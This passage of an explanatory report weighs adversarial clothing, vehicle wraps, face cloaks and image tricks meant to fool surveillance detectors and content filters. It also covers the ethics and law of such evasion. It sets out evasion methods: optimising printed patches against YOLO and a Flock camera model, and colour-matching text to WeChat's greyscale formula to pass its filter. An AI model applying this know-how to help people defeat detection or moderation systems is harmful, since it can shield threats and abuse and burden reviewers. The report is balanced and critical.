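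They are still optimistic about the approach, arguing that models trained with gradients will continue to rely on details that people don't see, so protectors will always be able to find noise that misleads these models. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues agree that new noise could be computed against CLIP, and expect it would work on all the other recognisers they tested. The disagreement is about how much new noise would help someone whose photographs are already in an operator's files with older noise.

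According to the survey, most protections have been tested mainly against "static or weakly adaptive adversaries", with little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks. The face cloaks fit this description. Their developers tested Fawkes and LowKey on commercial services in 2020 and 2021, but FaceCloak has so far been tested only on research models that were not adapted to counter it.

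## Do patterns on clothes and vehicles work against cameras?

A face cloak is part of the image file, so the recogniser receives nearly the same noise the program computed. A pattern on a shirt or a car has to be printed and then filmed. Printers can't reproduce every colour, sunlight and street lamps change how the printed colours look, and cloth folds as the wearer walks. Detail is also lost with distance. If a print 40 cm wide spans 30 pixels in the camera's picture, each pixel covers about 1.3 cm of cloth, and anything much finer averages out.

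In return, the noise can be visible. A shirt doesn't have to look almost identical to another shirt, so the limit d(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε no longer applies. The protector can choose any printable colours within the pattern but can't change anything outside it, such as the wearer's face or the street behind.

### Optimising over many views

Expectation over transformation, a method that Anish Athalye and others proposed in 2017, prepares a pattern for these conditions. The program simulates many views of the pattern and lowers the average score across them:

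min over *p* of the average over *t* of *s*(*t*(*p*))

Here *p* is the pattern and *t* is a randomly chosen view, with its own distance, angle, lighting and folds. *t*(*p*) is the picture a camera would take of someone wearing the pattern, and *s* is the detector's confidence that the picture contains a person. At each step, the program draws a new batch of views, computes the gradient of the average confidence over the batch and adjusts the pattern.

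The table shows invented scores for three patterns. The detector reports a person if the score is above 0.25.

| Pattern | Facing the camera | Turned by 30° | In shade | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A program that tested only the front view might choose A, which fails as soon as the wearer turns. Averaging the three views rules out A but ranks C above B, although C fails in the shade and B works in all three views. A pattern with a low average can therefore still fail in one view, and a surveillance camera may capture that view because it records many frames of each passer-by.

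### A patch that hides a person

YOLO (You Only Look Once) is a widely used family of open-source detectors. A YOLO detector proposes many boxes in a picture, scores each for how likely it is to contain an object, and discards those with low scores. If every box around a person scores too low, the detector misses that person.

In 2019, Biometric Update reported on *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras*, in which Simen Thys, Wiebe Van Ranst and Toon Goedemé of KU Leuven in Belgium exploited this. They computed a colourful patch that, as Futurism explained, people could print and hang around their necks. Their program placed the patch on people in photographs, varied its size, angle and brightness, and minimised

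*L* = *L*ₒ + α*L*ₚ + β*L*ᵥ

*L*ₒ is the detector's highest object score in the picture. *L*ₚ measures how far the patch's colours are from those a printer can produce, and *L*ᵥ measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, since very fine detail would be lost in printing and at a distance. The constants α and β set how much *L*ₚ and *L*ᵥ count.

Unlike a stiff patch, a T-shirt folds, which distorts the pattern printed on it. Researchers at Northeastern University and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab filmed people in T-shirts with a checkerboard print to measure how the squares shifted and bent, then accounted for those distortions when calculating their adversarial pattern. According to VentureBeat, their preprint claimed success rates against YOLOv2 of 79% in digital tests and 63% with a real shirt. A later version of the paper gives 57% for the real shirt.

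More recent work claims better results. Zhou (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, reports that printed garments reliably suppressed detection in indoor and outdoor recordings, and that the patterns transferred well between detectors. These are the developers' own tests. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), a review of earlier physical tests in the field, found that they were minimal and often an afterthought, and that they gave few details about the participants. The review, as quoted by VentureBeat (2020), adds that clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height and weight or how they wore the garment.

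### Person, face and number plate

A shirt that hides the wearer's body from a person detector such as YOLO may do nothing against face recognition, which needs only the face and can find it with a separate detector. A plate reader detects a vehicle or its plate and converts the characters into text. Any of these systems can fail while the others work. Advertisers and journalists often describe all such clothing as protection from facial recognition, even when it was tested only on a person detector.

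The Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* found that commercial products worked against some systems but not others. Its tester set a consumer security camera from Imou to send an alert whenever it detected a human, then walked past it wearing various products. Every garment from AntiAI Clothing and all four products from Yelo Pomelo prevented the alert. Glasses that block or reflect infrared light didn't prevent it, but they did stop an iPhone from recognising the tester's face. The garments failed against a program that estimates the position of the body.

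This is one of the few independent tests on a camera that people can buy, but it was informal, with one tester and one model of camera. The review doesn't mention repeated walks at different distances or a comparison with equally bulky ordinary clothes.

In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested disguises on people in front of working face recognition systems. They conclude that computed changes to digital pictures work well but do not capture the complexity of live recognition.

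### Swearingen's 31 million tests

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional from Kansas City, develops patterns for clothes and vehicles in a project called noRecognition. He told Wilmore (2026), in *No Recognition*, that the camera still films the wearer, but the software shouldn't log that a particular person walked past at a particular time. His program edits pictures of people in plain clothes, replacing the cloth with a generated pattern, and checks whether the detectors still respond. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a model learns from the score of each attempt.

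Swearingen had run 31.7 million digital tests by August 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports his claim that he has patterns that can defeat each of the 11 open-source detection algorithms he tested. No single pattern defeats all 11, however, and Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he is still searching for one that works across many models. A wearer would therefore have to know which detector a camera uses, or hope that the pattern works against it.

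The newsletter article *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases* gives the project's own success rates as 90% against a common person detector, 86% against face detection and 61.7% against a detector extracted from a deployed surveillance camera. Nearly all of these results come from simulated prints and cameras. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* adds that the 61.7% was 148 of 240 cases, and that Swearingen had full access to the models' parameters.

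A RAND report on military uses of adversarial attacks describes such white-box access and digital delivery as the best case for the attacker. White-box access to the extracted detector is realistic, however, because the same software runs on cameras in the street. The detector may come from Flock Safety, a US company whose roadside cameras read number plates for the police. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) describes how Swearingen took apart a model file from Flock's cameras.

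Even with that detector, a wearer who passes several cameras would probably be detected at least once. If the detector had an independent 61.7% chance of missing the wearer in each of five pictures, it would have a 9% chance of missing them in all five. Frames from a single camera are more alike, so the pattern would tend to work on all of them or fail on all of them.

The project uses one good control, a plain black panel the same size as each pattern, because a large print can hide a person simply by covering the body. If the black panel prevented detection in 10% of cases and the pattern in 65%, only 55 percentage points would be due to the pattern. The figure of 148 out of 240 is a raw count, so it presumably includes cases in which a black panel would also have worked.

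### A Toyota and a Flock camera

In his best-known physical test, Swearingen worked with Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars. They wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a pattern from his project and tested it on a roadside camera made by Flock. When he presented the project at the Def Con security conference in August, he said that the test had proved the pattern effective. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* noted that at that point there was no independent audit, and no raw log or complete video was public.

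Donut Media's video, which Carscoops (2026) described in September, shows more limited success. The camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. According to Swearingen, the camera doesn't save a picture if its confidence is below 75%, so the pattern only had to lower the score by about 15 points. After the team wrapped the body, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The team then covered the windows as well, and the camera failed to trigger.

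That result shows that a Flock camera can miss a heavily wrapped car, but not that the pattern was the reason. Carscoops mentions no run with a plain wrap over the body and windows, which would be the equivalent of the black panel. Covered windows might make a car harder to recognise whatever is printed on them. They also block the driver's view, so this version isn't a practical way to avoid the camera. Donut Media took part in the test, so it isn't an independent repetition.

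Backers of the clothing didn't wait for one. By 4 September, rawveg reports, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for T-shirts, hoodies and neck gaiters.

### Weckert's shirt

The artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor in Berlin, which use software to detect people and what they are doing, such as lying on the ground. In Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, he said he generated a pattern, then repeatedly measured how confidently the object detector YOLO found a person and adjusted the pattern until that confidence collapsed.

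In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, an article for 404 Media, the journalist Koebler (2026) reports that when he held the shirt in front of himself, the box labelled "PERSON" disappeared from the screen. It came back when he moved the shirt away and disappeared again when he put the shirt back.

Koebler is an outside witness, but he watched Weckert's demonstration rather than running his own test. He also held the shirt up instead of wearing it, so it may have had fewer folds and covered more of his body. He did not report comparing it with an ordinary shirt held the same way.

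The police won't say which software they use, and Weckert says he can't promise that the shirt works at Kottbusser Tor. He can vouch for it only against YOLO, the surrogate model he optimised it on, and he plans a new pattern for every new version.

### Shirts that look like number plates

Another kind of clothing is designed to trigger the classifier. In 2019, the designer Kate Rose presented garments covered in imitation number plates. The plates on her best-known T-shirt spell out the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches. If a plate reader detects one of these plates and reads its characters, it adds a false entry with a time and a place to the database.

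A shirt printed with number plates doesn't hide the wearer, and a plate reader still records the wearer's own car correctly. The shirt only adds false entries, and their effect depends on how many there are. Suppose a reader records 10,000 vehicles a day, and 20 people in such shirts each cause five false readings. These 100 entries make up about 1% of the day's records, and the operator can remove any that don't match a registered plate. An entry that matches one would pass this check, but it would falsely place somebody else's car at the scene.

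The shirts may also fail before the plate reader processes their text. Swearingen says Flock's cameras save a picture only when they detect a vehicle with 75% confidence. If so, a pedestrian's shirt will rarely be enough. Koebler mentions plate-covered shirts among earlier artists' projects and writes that many of those techniques no longer work, but he doesn't say which.

### What happens when the software changes?

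Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that such products are mostly "security theater". He argues that there is no reason to trust them without serious testing, and that even a tested garment may fail against the next version of the software. Weckert seems to accept the second point, since he plans new patterns. An earlier example is CV Dazzle, a set of make-up and hair designs that Adam Harvey created in 2010 to prevent face detection. According to Assodigitale, Harvey now warns that those designs no longer work.

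An operator can retrain its detector against a published pattern by buying clothing that carries it, photographing people wearing it and adding the pictures to the training data with the label "person". Swearingen therefore keeps his strongest patterns off the internet and generates a different one for each garment. That prevents the operator from training on the exact pattern, but patterns from the same program may be similar enough for a detector trained on some to recognise others. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' detector for face cloaks, for example, also recognised the cloaks of people who weren't in its training data.

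The reply to this objection is that operators can't replace their software quickly. Srugim's *השיטה שהופכת אנשים ל"בלתי נראים" למצלמות מעקב*, an Israeli news article, predicts that surveillance companies will retrain their models but says, without giving figures, that updating millions of installed cameras is complex and expensive. The argument is plausible for old cameras whose many owners each run their own detector, but weaker for a single company's network, where one update could presumably reach most of the cameras.

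How much a delay helps also depends on what the camera saves. If it records continuously, the operator can run a better detector on the old footage later, so the wearer has the same problem as someone who posted a cloaked portrait. If it saves footage only when it detects something, a pattern that prevents detection on the day leaves no picture to re-examine.

When a pattern fails, it can make the wearer easier to find. Schneier, in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, cites 404 Media's finding that US police departments had used Flock's network at least hundreds of times to search for people, with descriptions such as "person wearing orange vest and construction hat". Someone in a shirt with blurry globs of green and pink is just as easy to describe, and one frame in which the detector finds them may be enough for such a search. Swearingen wants to make patterns that look like ordinary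 clothing, which would reduce this risk but leave the program fewer colours and shapes to choose from, so effective patterns may be harder to make.

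## Who gains, who is harmed, and what does the law say?

In 2018, two groups altered pictures so that a platform's software couldn't read the words in them. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, did this while studying how the Chinese app WeChat censors political images. Supporters of QAnon, a false right-wing conspiracy theory, did it to get their memes past Facebook's software. The methods were so similar that any judgement about them has to rest on what each filter was for and what the pictures contained.

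### WeChat's filter and Facebook's

According to Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This* (2018), WeChat used two programs to filter pictures on Moments, a feed that users share with their contacts. One read the text in a picture and looked for banned keywords, and the other compared the picture with a list of banned pictures. Unlike a content classifier, neither program scored how likely a picture was to belong to a category.

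WeChat's text reader converted every picture to greyscale. The researchers worked out that it calculated brightness as 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, or something very close to it, with each colour on a scale from 0 to 1. Pure green therefore became a grey of 0.587. People could read green letters on a background of that grey, but the conversion made the letters and background identical. The researchers tested this method with six colours and 25 lists of banned keywords, and all 150 pictures passed the filter. In an earlier test, they had matched the background to a plain average of the red, green and blue values, and WeChat caught four of the six colours.

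WeChat's check of images against banned pictures was even easier to defeat. Citizen Lab's *How WeChat Filters Images for One Billion Users* shows that mirroring a banned picture of the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo was enough to get it past the filter.

Facebook announced its text reader, Rosetta, on 11 September 2018. WIRED's *QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook’s Meme-Reading AI* reports that QAnon's anonymous leader posted links to articles about Rosetta, and that followers then made memes with obscured fonts, distorted letters or backwards writing. WIRED found no clear evidence that this worked. QAnon posts were still on Facebook in August 2021, nearly a year after the company banned them. But Snopes' *QAnon Still Thrives on Facebook Nearly a Year After 'Ban'* (2021) reports that users had flagged several of these posts and Facebook had found no violation, so their survival is weak evidence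 that disguising text helps.

WeChat's filter hid pictures about a crackdown on human rights lawyers without telling the senders. Facebook used Rosetta to find hate speech and hoaxes that fact-checkers had debunked. Someone can consistently defend the altered picture of Liu and object to the altered memes. But a filter's purpose doesn't settle every case, because even a filter built for a good purpose makes mistakes. Anish Athalye, whom WIRED interviewed, points out that a post denouncing hate speech can look like hate speech. Its author would have a better reason to disguise it than someone posting actual hate speech.

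### The argument from unequal power

Brunton and Nissenbaum begin their defence of obfuscation with what people lose by refusing to be observed. People in a democracy can in theory decline most data collection, but they may then lose access to credit and insurance, pay more in shops and wait longer at road tolls. Whoever holds the data can also use it to deny them a job or a home. Noise gives people who can neither refuse nor negotiate a limited way to resist.

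This argument is strong against a state or a large advertiser but weaker against a volunteer who moderates a small forum, because the person adding noise may have more time and better tools than the volunteer.

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, object that security research treats anyone who interferes with a model as an attacker. That person may be a pro-democracy protester, a photographer who wants to publish pictures of a demonstration without exposing the people in them, or an academic checking a system for bias. Making the model more robust stops these people as well as criminals.

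Albert and colleagues also describe how an arms race could make surveillance more intrusive. Protesters cover their faces, so the state adopts software that recognises partly hidden faces. The protesters switch to patterned clothing and then to specially printed glasses, and the state starts identifying people by their irises or their walk. Albert and colleagues admit that this may sound far-fetched. The scenario also counts against noise to some extent, because if the protesters' glasses prompt the state to record how everyone walks, people who never wore them lose privacy too.

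### Changing what the system learns

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, make a broader argument that covers more than surveillance. A company chooses the settings of its system to serve its own interests and, at best, its own estimate of the public benefit. That estimate may leave out people who don't use the service. Write *B* for the true benefit to everyone affected. The harm is

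Δ*B* = *B*(θ\*) − *B*(θ°)

where θ\* stands for the settings the company chooses and θ° for those it would choose if it knew *B* and cared about it. A negative Δ*B* means that people are worse off than they could be. They know their own situation better than the company does, and they don't have to wait for it to cooperate. Kulynych and colleagues therefore propose protective optimization technologies, tools that change what goes into a system so that its own optimisation produces a less harmful result.

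Researchers simulated a defence against a credit-scoring classifier, using 1,000 past loan applications from Germany. The classifier had wrongly refused some applicants who had little money in the bank. The researchers calculated which additional loans a group of volunteers should take out and repay so that the bank's next model would treat such applicants better. Ten loans, equal to 1.25% of the training data, reduced wrongful refusals among these applicants by nine. When the data also included ordinary customers' new loans, the reduction was seven.

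This is poisoning in the technical sense, but the volunteers take out real loans and repay them, so nobody has to submit false data. The method requires volunteers with money and the right backgrounds, and the researchers assumed access to the bank's training data.

As a side effect, the retrained classifier also approved more loans to people who wouldn't repay them. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that this moves the harm to the bank, and that expensive loans can leave poor borrowers worse off in the long run. Their other case study had a similar problem. Slowing traffic on the streets of Leonia, New Jersey, would stop the navigation app Waze from sending motorway traffic through the town, but the drivers would probably go through another town instead.

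Kulynych and colleagues also expect that if several groups use such tools against each other, those with the most knowledge and resources will do best. That would undermine the argument from unequal power, because the people with the strongest claim to protection would be least able to get it.

### What it costs other people

The developer of a public tool can't choose who uses it. A cloak that hides Anna's portrait from a face search would also work for a romance scammer who has stolen her photographs, and a victim who searched for the face might fail to find the real Anna. Spelling tricks that protect a harmless post can also hide a threat from a moderator.

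The operator's response to noise can hurt people who never used it. The platform described earlier receives a million posts a day, of which 1,000 belong to the category the operator is looking for. Suppose noise lowers the classifier's recall from 90% to 80%, and the operator restores it by lowering the threshold, which raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% (these figures are invented). The lower threshold catches 100 more posts in that category but wrongly flags 9,990 more posts outside it. The queue grows to 20,880 flags a day, while the reviewers can check only 12,000. The operator has to hire more reviewers, leave flags unchecked or let software delete posts that nobody has looked at.

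Operators don't always react this way. Meta, for example, raised its thresholds in 2025. Little public evidence shows how often protective noise, rather than spam or abuse, leads an operator to tighten a threshold.

A flood of decoys directly takes up reviewers' time, and in the earlier example with 100,000 decoys, reviewers missed most of the posts they were looking for. If the queue consists of reports about threats or abuse, the people who made those reports wait longer or never get an answer. The senders may have a legitimate grievance against the operator, but much of the harm they cause falls on people who are not to blame for that grievance.

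### What it costs the protector

Trusting a protective tool too much can also harm its user, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warned about face cloaks. A cloak does not alert its user when it stops working. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* argues that inadequate testing is a safety problem as well as poor science.

The risk is greater where the operator works with the police. Since 2016, Chinese authorities have been able to use posts on WeChat Moments as evidence in legal proceedings, and Citizen Lab mentions users police arrested for "insulting police" there. Evading the filter doesn't protect the sender, because a mirrored picture that gets through is still visible to the sender's contacts, any of whom could report it.

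According to Smart, how to communicate such risks is one of the unsolved problems with these tools. A developer could at least state when a tool was last tested and against which models.

### One's own material and other people's services

Anna's altered portrait mainly affects how a machine classifies Anna. A flood of invented tips affects a service that other people use, and the senders have no material of their own to protect. AdNauseam falls between the two because it hides its user's interests but may also make advertisers pay for its clicks. Kulynych and colleagues list its desired outcome as "Ad Network destroyed", which goes well beyond protecting one person's profile.

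Computer-misuse law draws a similar distinction. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by transmitting data, and its definition of damage includes making a system or its data less available. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts intended to impair the operation of a computer. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court in London ruled that the company had implicitly consented to ordinary email by having an address, but not to messages sent to disrupt its system.

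A script that fills a tip line with junk could fall under such laws if the sender means to make the line unusable. One person typing one false tip is much less clearly covered, although ten thousand people doing so could have the same effect as the script. Other laws may also apply, such as those against false reports to the authorities.

Altering one's own photograph doesn't impair anyone's computer in this way, but it can break a platform's rules. Terms of service commonly prohibit fake accounts, automated activity and attempts to get around enforcement. The platform can close an account for breaking these terms without going to court, much as Google removed AdNauseam from its store.

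### The EU's duty to resist noise

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the developers of certain classifiers, not on people who try to mislead those classifiers. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial examples. If a system keeps learning while in use, they must also limit feedback loops in which its biased outputs influence its later inputs. A spam filter that trains on its own classifications has this kind of loop, but it wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

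The article requires developers to take measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. It doesn't require a classifier that nobody can mislead, which no developer could supply. But it makes no exception for protesters or anyone else with a good reason to mislead a system, so developers must do the hardening that Albert and colleagues worry about, unless another law prohibits the system.

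Whether a classifier is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on its use. Annex III covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration, and Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law. A face recogniser can therefore be high-risk, but scoring people's photographs doesn't by itself make a nudity filter high-risk.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Under the European Union's text of the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security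 rules for digital products also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the two overlap.

### Number plates in Florida

US states set their own rules on number plates. In Florida, knowingly obscuring a plate was a non-criminal traffic infraction until 1 October 2025, when it became a second-degree misdemeanour, punishable by up to 60 days in jail and a $500 fine (Florida Senate, 2025). The law, as quoted in WOGX's *New Florida license plate law*, covers anything that "interferes with the ability to record any feature or detail" of the plate. A driver can therefore break the law even if a person behind the car can read the number.

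Florida also created an offence for devices that hide or switch licence plates. Florida Senate's *License plate obscuring device prohibited; penalties* (2025) defines these as devices designed or adapted for installation on a motor vehicle. According to The Space Coast Rocket, possessing one is a second-degree misdemeanour, selling one is a first-degree misdemeanour, and using one to commit or escape from a crime is a felony.

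A shirt covered in imitation plates doesn't fit that definition because nobody installs it on a vehicle. A patterned wrap like Swearingen's is harder to classify. It can leave the plate in plain view, but if it works as intended, the camera saves no picture and so doesn't record the number.

Unlike portraits, number plates exist to identify a vehicle to strangers, for instance after a crash. Concealing a plate deprives other road users of information they may need, even if the driver only wants to avoid being tracked.

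### Withholding, auditing, appealing and banning

Withholding a photograph protects it more reliably than altering it, because an operator can't run a newer model on a file it never received. Tracker blockers withhold browsing data in the same way. Smart also describes data strikes, in which many people stop supplying data at once to put pressure on a company. But someone who posts nothing can still appear in a friend's pictures or walk past a camera, and Brunton and Nissenbaum's list of drawbacks shows why many people can't withhold much.

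Audits examine a classifier instead of evading it. Citizen Lab's researchers audited WeChat's filter by altering pictures to discover what it did. Smart credits audits that found racial bias in face recognition with helping to persuade several large companies to stop selling it to the police in June 2020. However, she warns that an audit can make a harmful use seem acceptable by showing how to do it more accurately. For example, a face recogniser can still be used to track people even if it works equally well on everyone.

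Auditors need information that can also help people evade the system. QAnon supporters apparently began altering their memes only after Facebook described Rosetta. Tarleton Gillespie, who studies content moderation, told WIRED that openness is still worth the risk because attacks reveal weaknesses that designers can fix. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess their risks and undergo audits. The Omnibus makes those obligations the starting point for assessing AI systems built into these platforms.

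Appeals are best suited to false positives, such as a marble statue that a filter mistakes for nudity. A successful appeal restores the picture and can give the operator a corrected label for training, whereas adversarial noise leaves the classifier's mistake in place for the next person. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms that remove a post to tell the user why and offer a way to complain. But people can appeal only if they know about the decision. WeChat didn't tell senders that it had hidden their pictures, and people identified by street cameras seldom find out.

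Smart considers policy often more satisfactory than evasion. A ban on a particular use of face recognition would protect people who have never heard of cloaks, and nobody would have to keep up with new models. But such a ban depends on a government willing to pass and enforce it. In China, the state itself holds companies legally responsible for censoring their users.

For such cases, Albert and colleagues want companies that sell machine-learning systems to turn away governments with poor human rights records, and to refuse to harden systems against protesters. They also propose that products log how clients use them and what attacks they encounter. These logs could expose abuse, but they might also record the protesters who tried to evade the system. They concede that voluntary commitments achieve little against governments that systematically violate human rights, as efforts to restrain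 the spyware industry have shown.
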